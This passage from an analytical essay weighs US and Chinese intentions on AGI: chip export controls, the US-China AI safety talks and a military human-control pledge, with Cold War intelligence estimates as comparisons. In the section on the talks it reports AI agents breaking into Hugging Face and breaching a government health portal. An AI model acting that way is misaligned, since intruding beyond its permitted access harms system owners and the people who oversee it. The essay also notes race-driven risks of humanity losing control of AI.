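| Laboratory goals | The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all name AGI as their goal | The head of Baidu thinks AGI is far off, and many companies concentrate on products |
| National project | Beijing has a state-backed AGI institute, and several provinces have programmes | No central effort pools the country's money, chips and researchers |

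A low AI budget can mean that a company does not want AGI or that it cannot afford to try. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders announced a combined $650 billion for 2026, by Brookings' count, which averages roughly nine times Alibaba's figure for each company. That gap would be strong evidence of different intentions if the companies had equal access to money and chips. But American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese investors are poorer and more cautious.

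How China uses the chips it already has is more revealing. ChinaTalk's believer argued that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could get enough chips. The sceptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had spread them among many small sites, some of them underused. A government determined to reach AGI quickly would have had reason to concentrate those chips. But local governments and competing companies owned many of them, which might have made this hard, so the scattering shows a lack of urgency only if Beijing could have prevented it.

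Beijing's treatment of imported chips is better evidence, because the government itself made the choice. After Washington allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there. The limits left China's laboratories with less computing power than they might have had. A government would be unlikely to accept that if it thought the next two years would decide the race.

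How much this shows depends on the policies being compared. Suppose an analyst considers three. In a sprint, the government concentrates its resources on reaching AGI first, within a few years. In a long pursuit, it supports AGI research but wants a secure supply of its own chips before it commits more. Under an applications-first policy, it treats AGI as a distant research topic. She starts by treating the three as equally likely, then estimates how likely each would be to produce the import limits and the sentence in the five-year plan. The figures are invented.

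| Policy | Starting odds | Chance of limiting H200 imports | Chance of a plan to "explore" AGI | Odds after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 33% | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| Long pursuit | 33% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Applications first | 33% | 50% | 30% | 29% |

The import limits make a sprint much less likely, but she needs the five-year plan to distinguish between the other two policies. She could be wrong about the sprint, because a government in a hurry might also refuse American chips if it feared that Washington would cut off the supply halfway through. If she raises the 10 per cent to 30 to allow for this, the probability of a sprint becomes 29 per cent, almost where it started. Her conclusion depends on how Chinese officials see that danger, which she cannot learn from the trade figures.

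The apparent lack of a national project has a similar weakness as evidence. ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic partly because it found no sign of a central push, and said it would change its view if official tone shifted and resources became concentrated at the same time. Those signs are worth watching for, but a secret project would also be missing from public sources. It would be easier to hide in its early stages, before it needed the electricity and equipment to run a cluster of 100,000 chips.

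### Disagreements inside China

ChinaTalk also concluded that people who ask "is China racing to AGI?" assume a single actor where there are many. The differences between these actors are easiest to see among scientists and companies. Qian quotes Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, as saying that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view. By contrast, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called AGI his company's destination, and several leading academics hope to reach it through robots that learn from the physical world.

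These scientists have some influence on China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, who thinks AGI requires machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired in April 2025. Qian also finds that the list of technologies in the new five-year plan closely follows what China's AGI researchers had been saying. If so, the researchers' speeches in 2024 and 2025 were a better guide to the plan than earlier government documents.

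State-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of the AI+ initiative because the government has promised to support that initiative. Readers in Washington may see a laboratory's proposal as proof that China wants only AI applications, and officials in Beijing may not know how much of the work is AGI research.

Different parts of the Chinese state have different priorities for AI. The industry ministry wants large models used in manufacturing. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, cares more about control. Baidu had a chatbot ready to demonstrate in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. The armed forces want systems they can use in war, and Janes reports that the new five-year plan prioritises their move to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned weapons. Domestic security agencies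 value AI for surveillance. None of these uses requires AI that matches human abilities in every area.

Different priorities can coexist. A ministry can put chatbots in factories while an institute studies AGI, and both can claim to be carrying out the same plan. But when one side's gain is another's loss, the central leadership has to choose. On chips, it backed Chinese chipmakers, which need customers, over the laboratories, which would benefit from Nvidia's products. In 2023, it put controlling chatbots' output ahead of releasing them quickly.

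Those decisions are intentions in Bratman's sense, because companies and agencies now plan around them. China's leaders have also decided that AI is a national priority and that the country should be among the world's leaders by 2030 and depend less on foreign technology. The new plan promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Doctrine has predicted these broad commitments well, and they have lasted for nearly a decade.

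There is much less evidence that the leaders have decided whether AGI deserves a concentrated national effort. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced, as many in American laboratories are, that AGI is near and will change everything. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not engage in unrestrained international competition. ChinaTalk's believer dismissed this as diplomacy, and the statement does not bind China. But the statement, the budgets and the import limits all fit a government that is keeping its options open. If that is right, Washington could not learn from any secret document whether China will make an all-out push for AGI in 2029.

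### What the record leaves open

The evidence as of early 2026 supports a fairly specific answer to whether China seeks AGI. Some of its leading laboratories do, the government supports research towards it, and a state-led sprint is unlikely. These intentions could change quickly if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough or an American one pulled far ahead.

Official language may not give much warning. Qian points out that Chinese companies are already automating AI development, which many American researchers regard as the fastest route to AGI, without describing it in those terms. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described the work in the language of the AI+ initiative. These are the developers' own claims,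 but an analyst who waited for the word "AGI" would have missed them.

None of this shows whether China would exploit American restraint, since even a country that wanted AGI might welcome more time to make it safe. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects Chinese leaders to reduce tension with Washington when doing so gives them time to strengthen their position. That is a reason for caution, though most governments would do the same. A more specific reason is that China intends to expand its chip industry whatever the United States does. If a pause covered only the training of advanced models, China could comply fully and still narrow the gap in computing power.

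The record is more encouraging about whether China could keep an agreement, because a government that licenses chatbots and approves purchases of foreign chips has ways to make its companies comply. That doesn't mean it would want to. The American agencies note that after Xi met Donald Trump in Busan in October 2025, Beijing agreed to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and began requiring export licences for some of them. This shows that China sometimes acts on a bargain with Washington, but it would give up far more by limiting AI than by controlling these chemicals. A ban on "AGI research" would also miss projects that Chinese laboratories call something else, so the terms would have to refer to things inspectors can check, such as the number of chips in a training run.

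China's official texts list purposes for AI but do not set out plans for using a lead. The State Council expected AI to strengthen defence, improve public services and help officials maintain social stability. In 2017 it pictured leadership in 2030 largely as a matter of research, skilled people and an industry worth a trillion yuan. It did not discuss what China would do with an advantage that no other country could match, and Chinese leaders who had one would have to decide how to use it.

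## How American AI policy has changed and how each side has responded to the other

Analysts in Beijing have to judge American intentions in much the same way, though American officials argue in public far more than Chinese ones do. Suppose that in October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, one of these analysts had to forecast American policy for November 2026. She could have predicted with some confidence that Washington would still want to stay ahead of China, but it would have been much harder to predict which chips Chinese companies could buy by then, or whether the two governments would be discussing AI safety.

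### A steady aim and changing rules

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, also wanted the United States to lead. In November 2026 his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

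The export rules that served this aim changed direction twice. The Biden administration kept tightening them, and in its last days it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers. Guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* explained at the time that the rule was partly meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped that rule. It blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them, and later allowed sales of the much stronger H200.

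| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts exports of advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden adds chips that Nvidia built to stay under the first limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Biden adds advanced memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump's officials require a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
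| May 2025 | They announce that they will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | They agree to license the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips abroad | Tighter |

An analyst who always expected the next decision to go the same way as the last would have been right about six of the eight decisions after the first, compared with five for one who always expected tightening. The first method missed both turning points, which matter most to a company deciding whether to wait for American chips. A longer or shorter list of decisions would change the scores.

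The model used earlier for a rival's willingness to accept limits, in which the rival may switch sides each year, also gives a rough measure of how changeable this policy is. If each year's last decision counts as that year's policy, export policy reversed twice in four yearly steps. The chance of exactly two reversals is 38 per cent if the yearly chance of switching is 0.5, 15 per cent if it is 0.2, and 5 per cent if it is 0.1. The record therefore suggests that export policy is about as likely to switch as to stay the same from one year to the next, although four steps are too few to rule out a steadier policy. The aim of leading China did not reverse, an outcome with a 66 per cent chance if the yearly chance of switching is 0.1, but only 6 per cent if it is 0.5.

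American officials can defend either refusing or selling chips to China as a way of staying ahead. Refusal slows Chinese laboratories, while sales earn money for American companies and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But selling the H200 is hard to square with Sullivan's standard of the largest possible lead. Bessent described the H200 as a second-tier chip and the best that China could buy under licence, which suggests that the Trump administration would settle for a smaller lead. The American aim is steady only in the loose sense of staying ahead, from which a Chinese company can infer very little about what it can buy.

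The rule of 16 November 2026 closed a gap in the earlier controls. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing power to Chinese customers since 2022. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company headquartered in China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than the largest American ones.

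The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in The National Law Review, explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The document containing the rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had written partly to deal with the same problem. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) links the two rules in its title.

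A careful analyst in Beijing could have expected something like this. In January 2025, ChinaTalk's guests were already discussing Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia, and the House of Representatives later passed a bill to cover remote access. But she could not have predicted the date from either, because it depended on a scandal.

### Who decides in Washington

In early November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added, "I understand both sides of it", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access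 to American AI* (2026).

The Commerce Department then issued the new rule, but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. An analyst might instead have expected Commerce to take the lead, because it administers the export controls, and the Treasury to favour accommodation, because Bessent was responsible for much of the trade negotiation with China and had reason to avoid a quarrel.

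Senators had also proposed reviewing licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after export, and making allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Trump's party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the defeat and the scandal both helped people in Washington who wanted tougher measures.

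Companies also press for different policies. Huang was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, and Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back as chief executive in the same month that the administration imposed some of its strictest controls. Nvidia did so within weeks. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it suggested that Trump himself believes in selling technology to China.

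Graham Allison's view that policy comes from bargaining among officials fits the events of November 2026 well, but Stephen Krasner's objection that a president chooses which officials to listen to better fits December 2025, when Trump opened the way for the H200. An analyst in Beijing therefore has to forecast both what Trump prefers and how much pressure would make him give way. One small help is that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology shortly before meeting its leaders, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the November rule on the day he left for Asia.

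### The talks, from Woodside to Shenzhen

American policy on AI talks also reversed twice. The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel. The leaders authorised further talks, which began in Geneva in 2024.

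The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. But in Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan saw this as a sign that the two countries could agree on something. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

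On his first day back in office, Trump had also revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. For most of the next year and a half, an analyst could reasonably have concluded that neither the talks nor the safety rules had deep support in Washington.

The administration returned to the talks after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials in both capitals were alarmed, and American officials told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that they had quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. At the summit, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).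 Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government can therefore want talks even if it doesn't want an agreement.

AI came up again in trade consultations that September, as the title of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) indicates. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, along with faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) did not call any of the results a major breakthrough.

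Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described to VOA, the American international broadcaster, how the channel might work. One government would warn the other if, for example, an autonomous AI agent broke into websites in either country. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. But Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it.

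Bessent set out American hopes for the next meeting on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The chip rule followed six days later.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent announced the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. This agreement is broader than the Peru agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

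The agreement is also much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary named no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, an army could let software choose all the targets.

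Neither government has offered a way to check the agreement, so it provides little evidence of what either intends. Each side can still quote it to the other, which may be of some use in a crisis.

That morning, Trump had told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The speech conflicts less with the military agreement than it seems to, because the agreement restricts how armies use AI and leaves companies free to build whatever they like. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Nothing the administration said in Shenzhen suggests that it would accept a limit on developing more capable models.

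The two governments had also swapped positions since Geneva, where the Americans worried about runaway AI and the Chinese did not want to discuss it. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An analyst who expected either government to keep its 2024 position would have been wrong. Xi's public language had changed less than his officials' behaviour, though, since China had already called for AI to stay under human control in an October 2023 governance initiative. Xi also gives up little by making this call while American companies build the most capable models, because strict limits would restrain those companies first.

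Little changed in the two weeks after the Shenzhen summit. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had reported before the summit that officials were expected to hold the first session of the new AI dialogue around that time, but AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview does not mention one. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

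### How Beijing reads Washington

Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's description of Chinese thinking, but the behaviour of the Chinese delegation in Geneva supports it. The suspicion is also reasonable given the evidence Chinese officials have, since a country that leads in AI could propose limits either because it fears the technology or because it wants to keep its lead.

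Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington mainly wants safety and an 80 per cent chance that it mainly wants to preserve its lead. She thinks it would propose limits on AI 70 per cent of the time if it mainly wanted safety, and 50 per cent of the time if it mainly wanted to preserve its lead. When Washington proposes limits, her estimate that it mainly wants safety rises from 20 to 26 per cent. Washington then imposes new chip controls, which she thinks it would do 30 per cent of the time if it mainly wanted safety and 80 per cent of the time if it mainly wanted to preserve its lead. Her estimate falls to 12 per cent, lower than it was before the proposal.

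The figures are invented, and the choice between safety and leadership is too stark, because many American officials want both. They may see chip controls as part of keeping a dangerous technology in safe hands. But this would reassure a Chinese official only if he believed that American leadership makes China safer.

Chinese officials' public statements follow the suspicious reading. The day after the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

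Zhou Mi, a researcher who works for China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University said that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving the policy. Chen still called it "technological containment", so in his account the American aim was fixed but the way to pursue it was still in dispute. That account fits the record since 2022 better than either a master plan or pure confusion.

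Zhou works for the ministry, and the Global Times belongs to the Party, so both men's remarks may also be messages to Washington. China's next action is more informative. Its commerce ministry had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could have let the suspension expire on 27 November, but extended it three days before then. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University explained that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but could still escalate if Washington went further.

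Waiting makes much more sense if Chinese leaders think the American policy debate could still be settled in their favor than if they think every agency is carrying out one plan to hold China back. But Xi also had a domestic reason to avoid a fight, since he faces a leadership congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. The extension fits either explanation, so it is only moderate evidence of how Chinese leaders interpret American policy.

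On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, addressed Chinese fears by denying that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China". He said it wanted strategic stability but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The same report says that disagreement among American officials was slowing progress on a memorandum on preventing military accidents. This gave Chinese readers some reason to doubt that Colby spoke for the whole government.

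Some American officials suspect China of the same trick. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it has little interest in AGI. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has often won concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party, and that Washington now regrets earlier bargains over trade and cybersecurity. If each side assumes that the other proposes limits only when it would gain from them, each has a reason to reject whatever the other proposes.

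### Whether each side changed the other

Responses like these could mean that one government has changed what the other wants, or only how the other goes about getting it. One way to separate the two is to ask how likely a policy would have been without the rival's move. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate how much of a disease is due to smoking:

share due to the move = (chance with it − chance without it) ÷ chance with it

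China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the State Council's AI plan of 2017 showed concern about high-end chips. Both came well before the American chip controls of October 2022, which are commonly said to have made China seek self-sufficiency. Importing less from Nvidia is a newer policy. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips and Beijing let them. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. With invented figures that fit this history, the calculation gives very different answers for seeking self-sufficiency and for importing less from Nvidia.

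| Chinese policy | Chance with American controls | Chance without them | Share due to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a domestic chip industry | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Limiting imports of a good American chip | 50% | 10% | 80% |

The 80 per cent figure is the less certain result. Chinese chips were also much better in 2026 than in 2021, so Beijing might have started protecting its chipmakers without American pressure. If the chance of its doing so anyway was 30 per cent rather than 10, the controls account for only 40 per cent of the policy. Even so, the controls seem to have affected China's methods and urgency far more than its aim.

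Loosening the controls did not undo their effect. Beijing limited H200 imports after Trump allowed the sales, perhaps because it had always wanted its own chip industry, or because it had learned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. If the second explanation is right, the policy reversals did lasting damage that no single decision would have done. Investors expected the November rule to push China further towards domestic chips. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6 per cent at their lowest that day, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

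Each side's tactics have clearly influenced the other's. American controls on chip exports encouraged Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. That prospect helped prompt the November rule. China announced its ban on mineral exports to the United States in December 2024 in response to Biden's latest chip controls, and its hold over critical minerals helped force Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. The two governments then reached an unspoken bargain in which China supplied minerals and the United States held off on new technology restrictions. Washington broke its side of the bargain in November 2026, largely for domestic reasons. Throughout, the United States kept trying to lead, while China kept trying to catch up and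 depend less on American technology.

A more worrying possibility is that talk of an AI race creates one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that the language of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety even if no race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes the belief that the United States and China are racing to a superintelligence that would give the winner lasting dominance. He still considers it plausible that a leader in AI could at some point make its advantage permanent, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he worries about what follows when governments assume that the other side is already racing for that advantage.

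Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke one. Their examples of race talk include a congressional commission's 2024 call for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that a race would make three disasters more likely: the United States could be overtaken, the two countries could go to war, or humanity could lose control of the AI.

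The evidence that American talk of an AI race has changed China's aims is thin so far. The timing offers some support, since Beijing put AGI into its five-year plan in March 2026, after more than a year of such talk. But Chinese scientists had been pressing for AGI research for their own reasons, and the success of ChatGPT and later models would have attracted the leadership's attention whatever American politicians said. Beijing has also limited imports of H200 chips, which would be a strange choice if American rhetoric had frightened it into racing.

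Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Trump likewise cited American leadership as his reason for avoiding new guardrails. A belief about China's intentions can therefore make the United States race whether or not the belief is true. Chinese analysts would then have good grounds for thinking that America is racing, and the American belief about China could later become true.

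Mythos changed policy differently because it affected both governments at once. Sullivan dated the Trump administration's return to the talks to the few weeks after Mythos appeared, rather than to any Chinese concession, which suggests that Chinese diplomacy did not cause it. The trade truce probably helped, since Trump and Xi already had a summit planned, but the truce was six months old by then and had not revived the AI talks by itself. The summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents gave the two governments another shared problem just before they agreed on the incident channel.

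An analyst in 2025 could not have known when such a model would appear, but she could have correctly forecast that the two governments would start talking again if one frightened them both. Forecasting how far the talks would go is harder, because such a shock also gives each side more reason to compete. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows while China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that the heads of China's top laboratories had already been complaining about a lack of computing power.

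## How well analysts have estimated rivals' intentions

Most current judgments about Chinese and American AI intentions are too recent to check. Historians can check older estimates against what the rival did and, where archives have opened, what its officials were planning. Two famous American estimates of Soviet intentions went wrong in different ways.

### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of weapons to Cuba, and American intelligence agencies had to assess whether nuclear missiles would follow. On 19 September, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), they judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They saw that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but considered such a step "incompatible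 with Soviet practice to date". They gave no numerical probability. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Moscow had settled on its missile plan and was hiding it. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written a month after the missiles were discovered, concluded that Moscow must have decided by the spring. The secrecy went beyond even what Sebastian Rosato expects of great powers. According to Heitchue (2022), a small group of senior officials carried every document by hand. They named the operation Anadyr, after a town in Siberia, so that even their colleagues would think it was an exercise in the far north.

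Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the estimate, drew the same distinction between hidden and unsettled matters in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The number of Soviet bombers was hidden from his analysts, but nobody yet knew what Soviet policy in Cuba would be a year ahead, because Soviet leaders might have postponed the decision or might later reverse it.

Kent's analysts had very little direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from the six months before the discovery and found eight that might have referred to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have alarmed the analysts, but none had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and Americans were so angry about Cuba that putting missiles there seemed far too dangerous.

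The analysts may well have been right that Moscow wanted to protect Castro, but they were wrong about how it planned to do so. Kent admitted that they had not argued that missiles might protect him better than conventional weapons.

Kent defended his analysts by arguing that they had judged the American mood correctly and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not. They missed the decision, he wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". This partly excuses them, but it also shows that analysts can't estimate a rival's plans from its interests alone. They also have to know what the rival believes, including its mistaken beliefs. A Chinese leader who mistakenly thought AGI was a year away might order a sprint that a better-informed leader would reject.

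One miss does not prove that the estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the shortage of alarming reports should have provided little reassurance. If the analysts had initially put the chance of missiles at 10 per cent, they might have expected to see no clear reports by September 80 per cent of the time if missiles were coming and 95 per cent of the time if they were not. The lack of reports would then have lowered their estimate only to 9 per cent. Officials who read that figure could have asked for more reconnaissance flights, but they could not tell from "incompatible with Soviet practice" whether the analysts meant 9 per cent or 1 per cent.

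Kent also considered how analysts might avoid such embarrassments. They could refuse to make an estimate, but that would be useless to a planner. They could always predict the worst, but officials would eventually stop listening or panic. He had little faith in role-playing either. One intelligence service had recruited former Communists to act as the Soviet leadership, and they produced flawless Marxist solutions that no real Soviet leader would have considered. Smith (2007) notes in *The Perils of Analysis* that Kent's article describes many of the mental traps analysts fall into, and concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

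### Team B and the Soviet archives

In 1976 the director of central intelligence invited a group of outsiders, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to reassess Soviet aims using the agencies' own data. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts, and gave them twelve weeks.

In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), Team B complained that US intelligence agencies relied on satellites and listening devices, which could detect weapons but not the reasons for building them. The agencies then filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. As Team B pointed out, the agencies had seen no reason in 1964 to believe that Moscow wanted to match the American force of intercontinental missiles, but by 1970 the Soviet force was larger.

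Team B gave more weight to Soviet doctrine. It concluded that Moscow had an "undeviating" commitment to global hegemony and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It also warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. American agencies had believed that half the warheads from the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres.

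That difference mattered because Americans feared an attack on their missile silos. If a warhead destroys any silo within r metres, and half of all warheads land within c metres of the target, then:

P(one warhead destroys the silo) = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo if it lands within 350 metres. If half of an attacker's warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, one warhead has a 74 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two have a 93 per cent chance if both work properly and miss independently. If half land within 400 metres instead, the chances fall to 41 and 65 per cent. An attacker using two warheads per silo would leave about 70 of 1,000 American missiles in the first case and about 350 in the second. The more accurate force looks much more like one built to strike first, so analysts who misjudge the accuracy of a rival's missiles can easily misjudge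 its intentions.

Podvig found that American agencies had credited the Soviet Union with a capability it barely reached a decade later, in 1991. The agencies had already overrated the accuracy of earlier Soviet missiles before Team B met, so Team B was not the only source of the error. Podvig also found that Moscow concentrated its money and effort on protecting its missiles, making some of them mobile and building early-warning systems, all of which help a country that expects to be hit first. It did not deploy a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. He attributes the buildup mainly to the momentum of the defence industry, though he does not claim that Soviet programmes were benign.

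Interviews with former Soviet officials support much of this. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995. The contractor concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and overlooked the power of the defence industry, which built weapons the armed forces had not asked for. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role. Unlike the missile records, the interviews also depend on the memories of former officials, who have reasons to remember themselves as peaceable.

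| Team B's judgment | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Moscow wanted nuclear superiority | Largely right about missile numbers, though officials said they feared falling behind |
| Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war | A 1968 defence ministry study found that they could not, and interviewees said no leader believed the official line |
| A threat might peak in 1980–83 | Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most American silos |
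| Moscow sought global hegemony | Missile records and interviews about nuclear planning cannot settle this |

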